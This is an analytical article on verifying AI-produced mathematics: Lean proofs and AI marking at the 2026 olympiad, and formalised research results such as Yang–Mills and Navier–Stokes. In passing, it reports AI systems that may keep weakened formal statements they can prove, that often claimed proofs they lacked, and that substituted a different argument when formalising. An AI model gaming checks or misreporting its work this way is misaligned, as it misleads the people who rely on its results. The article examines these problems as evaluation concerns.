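The expert's mistakes raise the score by 6 points, and the system's failures in Lean lower it by 28, so the two scores for the same mathematics differ by 34 points. If the developers taught the system to express 36 of its correct arguments in Lean instead of 12, the gap would shrink to 10 points, even though the system had no new mathematical ideas.

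The expert in this example passes one flawed proof in ten, close to the estimate from the Open Proof Corpus. The same error rate inflates the score more on the hardest problems, where correct proofs are rare. Real markers also fail some correct proofs, which lowers the score, but nobody has measured both error rates well enough to correct for them.

If the formal statements are right, a system has proved at least as many problems as its Lean score shows, and it may be able to solve many more. A score for proofs written in English could be too high or too low. One accepted Lean proof is enough to show that a system can prove a particular theorem, but a failure in Lean is poor evidence that it can't, as LEAP's results with Gemini 3.1 Pro show.

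Developers also need to know why a Lean proof failed, because mathematical errors and coding errors call for different repairs. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to tell them apart. If the judge attributes the failure to the code, the system keeps its argument and rewrites the Lean proof. If the judge attributes it to the mathematics, the system goes back to the original problem. In one example, from an American school competition, the system had derived π⁷ instead of the correct answer, π⁶, an error that rewriting the Lean code could not have fixed.

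MathArena has moved away from expert marking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a current set of tests based on recent research papers. One, ArXivLean, requires proofs in Lean. Another, BrokenArXiv, asks models to prove statements known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the AI judge only has to check whether the model claims to have one, without finding the error. In 2025, the models in the Open Proof Corpus had acknowledged failing to solve the problem in 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. On the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement.

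## Full marks by both routes at the 2026 Olympiad

At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, AI systems reached 42 out of 42 both with Lean proofs and with proofs marked by people or other AI models. Axiom Math published Lean proofs of all six problems, produced by its system AxiomProver. News reports credited two Chinese entries, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia, with full marks. Some publicly available models also received full marks in tests outside the olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

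A perfect score avoids the 2025 disputes over confidential mark schemes and partial credit, since neither matters when every solution is complete and correct. The remaining questions are whether each proof is complete and whether it solves the problem on the exam paper.

### Who marked the Chinese entries

RedNote is a Shanghai company best known for its social network, Xiaohongshu. Two days after the contest ended, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model was still in beta and was the lightest of three in its family.

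RedNote described the rules in an AFP report carried by GMA Network. AI developers received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit and without any human intervention. RedNote said the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. It also claimed that no language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's "official judging process".

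This sounds more orderly than 2025, when coordinators complained that company staff approached them with laptops at the closing party. The deadline is useful because good solutions soon appear online, and companies can't use them to improve proofs they have already submitted. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) covered all six problems by 17 July, three days before the olympiad ended.

The ban on human help is harder to enforce. As in 2025, the IMO can't tell from the proofs whether people helped, so it can't check compliance unless someone independent watches the run.

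The evidence that IMO organisers marked dots-note-3.0 is RedNote's own account, which is weaker than the public confirmation Google DeepMind had for its 2025 result. Huawei's statement that Celia had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several fields of mathematics is not evidence of who marked it. If the submission rules applied to every company, as RedNote's description suggests, Celia probably went through the same process.

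To recheck either score, a reader needs the proofs that the markers read. RedNote promised in July to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", but the model alone would not be enough. An outsider could run it on the six problems a hundred times to measure how often it solves them all, which in some ways would be more informative than the original score. But those runs would produce new proofs. These could all be correct even if a marker had missed a gap in July, or they could contain errors even if the July proofs were correct, because the model may have been unusually lucky in July.

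### Who writes AxiomProver's questions

Anyone with a copy of AxiomProver's Lean files can recheck them with the kernel, without access to the model or help from Axiom. As with AlphaProof, a person still has to compare the formal statements with the exam paper.

In 2024, people at Google DeepMind wrote the formal statements by hand. Axiom normally has its model, AxiomProver, write them. Researchers give the model a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and then proves it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The files for one of the company's research projects, Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, include the instruction given to the system, which was simply to read a conjecture and formalize it.

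If Axiom followed this practice at the olympiad, the same system wrote the formal questions and answered them. This could have made a problem easier unintentionally, because a system that tries several translations and keeps whichever one it can prove will tend to keep translations that are weaker than the original problem.

Problem 1 shows what a reader would look for. On the IMO's paper, Confucius has a blackboard of integers greater than 1. In each move he chooses two numbers that are greater than 1 and replaces them, using their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. Contestants have to prove that after finitely many moves exactly one number greater than 1 is left, and that its value doesn't depend on his choices. The second part could look like this in Lean:

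```
theorem part_two (start b₁ b₂ : Board)
    (h₁ : Finished start b₁) (h₂ : Finished start b₂) :
    last b₁ = last b₂ := by
  sorry
```

Here `Finished start b₁` means that a game beginning with the board `start` can end with the board b₁, and `last` is the remaining number greater than 1. The theorem compares two finished games that began with the same board.

If the translator forgets that Confucius may choose only numbers greater than 1, Confucius can always make another move, for example by choosing two 1s, so no game ends. No boards then satisfy the assumptions h₁ and h₂, so Lean would accept a short proof that doesn't involve divisors. The first part of the problem would expose this mistake, because its claim that every game ends would be false and impossible to prove. But if the translator had also weakened the first part to cover only games that end, both theorems would be vacuously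 true, and Lean would accept proofs of both.

The problem has no answer to fill in, so nobody has to ask where the answer came from, as they did with all five non-geometry problems in 2025. Problem 5, a functional equation, requires an answer, so a reader should check that the answer in the theorem doesn't just restate the equation.

The files for Axiom's partition project include instructions for checking its proofs with comparator. This check would not catch a bad translation if the statement supplied to comparator is AxiomProver's own. A more independent test would start with a statement written by someone else. Since comparator requires an exact match, the tester would also need a Lean proof that Axiom's version implies the independent one. For a simple difference, such as two ways of representing the blackboard, this proof might be a page of routine work.

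In 2025, Myers called for a common Lean version of the problems. This would be useful for testing AxiomProver's output but not as its input, because the system usually takes English and returns Lean.

### A geometry problem in Lean

Problem 2 was a geometry problem about a triangle and the midpoints of two of its sides. Google DeepMind in 2024 and ByteDance in 2025 had earned their geometry points with engines outside Lean. In 2026 all six problems were proved in Lean, so its kernel checked the proofs for all 42 points.

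The hard part of such a proof may be something an English solution barely mentions. Evan Chen writes in his notes that he typically uses directed angles "without further comment" instead of working around configuration issues. Olympiad readers accept this convention, which AlphaGeometry 2 also uses. In Lean, the system has to state the angles precisely and prove that the argument works for every triangle the problem allows.

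Axiom had already argued that a separate geometry program wasn't essential. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a heading from the company's account of that contest, "Geometry Engine Is Not A Must-Have". The example was a problem involving a circumcentre, the centre of the circle through a triangle's three corners. One Putnam problem is weak evidence about olympiad geometry, where most proofs depend on long chains of angles and lengths, but a complete Lean proof of an IMO geometry problem is considerably stronger.

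The statement of Problem 2 needs particular care because even the experts in the *MechGeo* study approved some false geometry statements. A false statement would at least have stopped AxiomProver from finding a proof, but an extra assumption, such as that the triangle has no obtuse angle, would have made the problem easier without any sign of an error.

Zhao also noted that Axiom said it had verified its Putnam proofs with SafeVerify. A company's own check can catch accidents, but its main value to outsiders is that they can repeat it. For the olympiad files, they would need to use the same version of Lean, list the axioms, run comparator and read six statements. None of these steps would show whether a person had helped the system, or how many failed attempts preceded the proofs. Establishing either would require logs, and someone would have to vouch for them.

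### Public models with AI markers

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding agent, tested eight models on the same problems and published their solutions. Its write-up, *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, describes the marking in enough detail to criticise. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked each proof without being told which model had written it, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled disagreements. The markers had a rubric and reference solutions, some in Lean. The official mark schemes are confidential, so Cline presumably wrote the rubric itself.

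| Model | Points | Complete solutions | Points for other solutions | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | 0 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | 6 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | 7 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | 9 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | 9 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | 9 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | 0 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 1 | 9 | $0.23 |

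The headline result, a gold medal for 12 cents, depends on partial credit. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. It completed Problems 1, 4 and 5, as did GLM 5.2, which scored 21. AI models awarded DeepSeek V4 Flash the other nine points for unfinished or flawed work on the remaining three problems. If they were too generous by two points, it should have missed gold. An error of this size is quite possible, since earlier studies found AI markers giving credit for arguments whose central claim was false.

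Cline also ran every model several times and counted its best score on each problem, whereas a student can't hand in several scripts and keep the highest mark. With AI markers, taking the best score also favours proofs that were marked too generously. If a marker passes one flawed proof in ten, and its errors are independent, a model that writes five flawed proofs of a problem has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one passes. Lean avoids this problem because it rejects a flawed proof every time.

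A marker can use the Lean solutions in the reference material to confirm that an answer is right and to see one valid route to it. The marker still has to decide whether the English proof, which may take another route, has a gap, so this is not a formal check.

Some of Cline's precautions were sensible. It told the models not to use the internet, gave them only a tool for submitting a solution, and checked the records of their work for browsing. The tool restriction probably mattered most, since solutions were online and a model can ignore an instruction. Cline also fixed faults in its software that appeared in the first runs, so that models wouldn't lose points for failing to use the tool correctly.

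The solutions are public, so anyone who doubts a mark can read the proof and mark it again. The single point Claude Fable 5 lost on Problem 3 would be a good one to check first. Sol's perfect score has more support than the others because Cline links to three other groups that also got 42 from it with different settings.

Deedy Das, a partner at a US investment firm according to GMA Network, ran another public test, of seven general models. Sol, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 all received full marks. Cline's markers gave Kimi K3 four points on Problem 2 and three on Problem 6, which put its total seven points lower. Kimi K3 may have done better in Das's test because language models write a different proof each time, or the marking there may have been more lenient. Comparing its proofs of those two problems across the tests would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does that and finds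 out who or what marked Das's scripts, the three scores of 42 are weak evidence that the models are equally good.

### What is left for a full score to measure

Epoch AI argued that the 2025 olympiad revealed little about AI progress, because the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do and the sixth was much harder. A perfect score in 2026 has a simpler limitation, which is that it doesn't show how far beyond the top of the scale a system might go.

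Six problems are also too few to measure reliability. A system that independently solves each problem half the time has only a one in 64 chance of solving all six with one attempt at each. With five attempts at each and the best one counted, the chance rises to 83%. A company that reports a score of 42 without the number of attempts could have an extremely reliable system or a fairly erratic one given many attempts.

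The systems differ more clearly in cost. In Cline's test, Fable 5 cost about five times as much as Sol and scored one point less. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about a twenty-seventh as much as Sol but completed half as many problems. These prices cover only each model's best run, so they understate the cost of obtaining the scores. A fair price would include every attempt needed to reach the result and the cost of identifying the correct one. Identifying it takes only computing time for a Lean proof but may take an expert several hours for an English proof.

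Axiom's earlier releases show roughly how much time and computing a Lean proof requires. At the Putnam competition in December 2025, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems within the exam time and the other four over the following days. According to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company each set of problems as that part of the exam began. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists run times of 110, 185 and 165 minutes for the first three problems. The system used 21 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) on these three problems. Run times and token counts for every perfect score in 2026 would make a more useful ranking than the scores do.

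Readability is harder to measure. AxiomProver's proof of the third Putnam problem has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. Few people would read that to learn why the result is true, which may be why Axiom published a commentary with the proofs. A good English solution to an olympiad problem can fit on a page or two and teach the reader an idea, so two systems that both score 42 points may differ greatly in how much a mathematician could learn from their proofs.

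## Machine-checked research proofs that still needed expert review

An olympiad committee fixes the wording of each problem and knows the answer before the exam. Researchers often have neither a fixed wording nor a known answer, so people have more to decide after Lean accepts a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the proof and accepted it in November.

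Yang–Mills theories describe forces between particles, such as the strong nuclear force. "Pure" Yang–Mills theories include the particles that carry a force but not matter. Physicists have relied on these theories for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Proving that it is well defined is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, about the masses of the theory's particles, is still open.

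### What the Yang–Mills committee had to decide

OpenAI announced this result together with others in mathematics and computer science, and arranged a team of outside "shepherds" for each one. According to the Chinese news site DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the shepherds had to understand and verify the proof, explain it readably, check which earlier work it drew on, and decide how to publish the material.

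The Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). Because Lean had checked the steps, the reviewers could concentrate on what the proof was supposed to establish. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the informal one.

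Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Passing these tests is better evidence than proving the original theorem, because OpenAI didn't write them.

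A simplified example shows how a theorem like this can be too weak. Suppose a formal theorem asserted only that some quantum field theory exists with the general properties physicists expect of all of them, such as agreement with special relativity. Physicists already know how to construct "free" theories, in which particles never affect one another, and any of these would satisfy the theorem. Lean would then accept a proof that had nothing to do with Yang–Mills theory. To prevent this, the theorem must include conditions that connect the constructed theory with the Yang–Mills equations. The committee did not describe the missing condition in its November statement, and OpenAI's first version was presumably much closer to the target than this example.

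Someone had to choose those conditions because *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, is in prose. Jaffe also sat on the review committee, so one of the people judging the formal theorem had helped write the problem. Google DeepMind had a similar advantage in 2024 with Joseph Myers as a marker.

The reviewers then concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, but not who first thought of an argument, so finding the source takes someone who knows the literature. The kernel checks a known lemma the same way whether the system rediscovered it or learned it from a paper in its training data.

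How much was new depends partly on whether one counts the conclusion or its proof. The proof was new, but Huxiu reports that physicists already took the theory's existence for granted and see the proof as firming up that conclusion. Novelty does not affect olympiad scores, so a student who reproduces a well-known argument earns the same seven points as one who invents a new one.

### Reading the statement of a research theorem

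The Lean statement of Problem 6 of 2024 is eleven lines long, excluding comments. Its terms come from Mathlib, whose definitions many people have examined, except for "aquaesulian", which is defined in the statement. Translators still get statements like this wrong, but a second reader can check one in an afternoon.

Some research problems are just as easy to state. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version with a deliberate mistake. It lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. No one could prove it, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed, while an expert would notice the mistake at once.

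Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code when the post appeared in November. The post's other example is Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, each finite simple group belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file that states Axiom's theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

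According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If an error in a definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with another group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But as with contest problems, a statement can be proved even if it is too weak, for example because its definitions admit extra groups.

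Errors can also enter after the first proof. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes connecting two large Lean repositories to formalise a result about the largest sporadic group. In such a project, definitions written by different people or systems must mean the same thing, and must still do so after someone updates one of the repositories. The library may continue to compile while its users lose track of what its theorems mean. Guu calls the accumulation of definitions and results that nobody has interpreted carefully "semantic debt", and sees no substitute for the judgment of maintainers and expert communities. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of thirty-two mathematicians at Harvard in October, similarly recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction and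 upkeep of shared libraries.

Size also limits who can run the mechanical part of the check. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, which has 13 million lines. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can recheck a Lean proof, but few people own a computer like that. The olympiad proofs are tiny by comparison, even those with several thousand lines.

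A problem whose answer is already known is much easier to use as a test. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 research problems that other physicists had solved but never published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it found subtle errors in several of those solutions, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Even with these errors, the answer key gave the researchers something to compare with the model's answers. Raju doesn't plan a second version because only open research would now be hard enough, and he said that asking a model about open research is "not an evaluation".

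Olympiad organisers have worked solutions as well as answers, which helps in checking that a problem has been translated correctly into a formal statement. If a system proves a hard problem in three lines, or without a condition that every known solution uses, someone will suspect an error in the translation. The Yang–Mills reviewers had no earlier complete proof to compare with OpenAI's.

### When the Lean proof differs from the English one

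Research results usually come with a paper that people can read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a Lean check often doesn't cover that paper, though readers may assume it does. Their main example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI proved that it can, and published an English paper alongside a Lean proof.

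Bastounis and colleagues describe how a system typically turns an English proof into Lean. The system starts with a correct formal statement of the theorem, drafts a Lean proof using the English proof as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't check whether the finished Lean proof follows the original reasoning. If the English proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

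They demonstrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The assertion is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x is less than 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is valid even though the argument they supplied is wrong.

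In another experiment, the model replaced a correct proof with a different correct one. The theorem concerns a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i. The English proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries are nonzero. The Lean proof skips this step and shows directly that the quantity in question is a sum of squares, so it leaves the English proof's change of coordinates unchecked.

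The discrepancies in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper are more technical. One lemma takes a function F of two periodic variables and gives a second function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. Controlling m derivatives of this second function requires m + 4 derivatives of F in the English version but m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem, so the Lean theorem is weaker.

The difference comes from how each version adds up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies, and each controlled derivative of F makes the waves of high frequency k shrink faster by a factor of k. Solving the equation can lose one such factor, so with four extra derivatives the waves shrink like 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency close to k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about 1/k², and the sum over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof relies on a general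 result that applies only when the waves shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires a fifth derivative. The English calculation seems sound, so here Lean left a step unchecked but didn't expose a mistake.

A second discrepancy is in an estimate used to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The English paper bounds a term involving pressure by a quantity that depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues found no way to recover the English bound from the Lean one. The Lean version is better in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the English version allows for exceptional moments.

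They don't claim that OpenAI's English proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. OpenAI described its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description is accurate if it means the main theorem, but the two examples show that it is wrong if it includes every lemma. The distinction matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work, because only the English proof supports the version with four derivatives.

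Bastounis and colleagues traced both discrepancies through the code by hand. They also consulted GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with them, but its agreement adds little because they had told it what they suspected. They considered having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English and comparing the two texts, but someone would then have to check the new translation.

The most ambitious claim by Bastounis and colleagues is that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting for every computer program whether it will ever stop. No program can do that, so none could translate every mathematical text faithfully either. But this claim covers all texts, including ones built to be difficult, and people can still check a particular translation, as the group did for parts of the Navier–Stokes paper. Such checking is slow and requires someone who can read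 both versions.

AI-written Lean is often hard to learn from, which limits its use as a substitute for the English paper. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. A good intermediate result shortens a proof because the author proves it once and uses it several times. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's, the intermediate results made the proof longer than it would have been without them. Some of the obvious differences disappeared on closer inspection, since OpenAI's proofs were longer mainly because they used more automated tactics. But the excess of unhelpful intermediate results remained, and it resembles the pointless induction in AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2.

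### Advice on releasing AI-generated mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and said it was looking for the best way to inform mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, who marked AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, and Edward Witten. Members are unpaid and have no power over what a company does. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they signed nothing restricting their public statements beyond the usual confidentiality requirements.

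AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that continue anyway, which should release significant results responsibly, in a way that supports human understanding. AGMAI bases this on the established norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors of important results also give talks and answer questions from colleagues. But an AI system can now produce an argument that the person who requested it can't understand, verify or take responsibility for.

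A Lean proof meets only part of this norm. It provides strong evidence that a theorem is correct, but it can pass the check without anyone understanding the argument or being able to answer questions about it.

On 6 October OpenAI published its results in an online repository and said it had drawn on the group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what it provided:

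- procedures for revising the papers and citing them
- Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow
- ten summaries of the model's reasoning
- estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted

The last item is more than either OpenAI or Google DeepMind disclosed about its olympiad score in 2025. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results, improve citations and explanations in future releases, and keep looking for a repository run by the mathematical community.

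OpenAI did not agree to stop testing, writing that evaluating its internal models on mathematics remained important. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), issued the next day, the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the advisory group's position. The statement is right that OpenAI rejected the advisory group's first request. But the group had written its other recommendations expecting that companies might reject it, and OpenAI followed some of them.

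The norm about understanding is harder to reconcile with the release, which contained 722 papers. OpenAI's announcement did not claim that anyone there understood all of them. According to Xena's post, three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean would have caught. About 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it did.

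The experts reviewed the Yang–Mills proof before its public release. Critics objected to the delay. Douglas and colleagues acknowledged good arguments on both sides, but experience had persuaded them that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile because the proof can then appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They compared this delay to the few days that preprint servers take to examine new submissions. The overly weak theorem and the missing credit support their case, since readers of an immediate release would have had to find both problems themselves. Critics could answer that with a public release, more readers might have found them sooner.

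The committee also decided that a group shouldn't set the delay policy it applies, and called for physicists to discuss such a policy openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, the committee will no longer hold anything back. On 25 November it released the rest of the material it had received from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it knew about.
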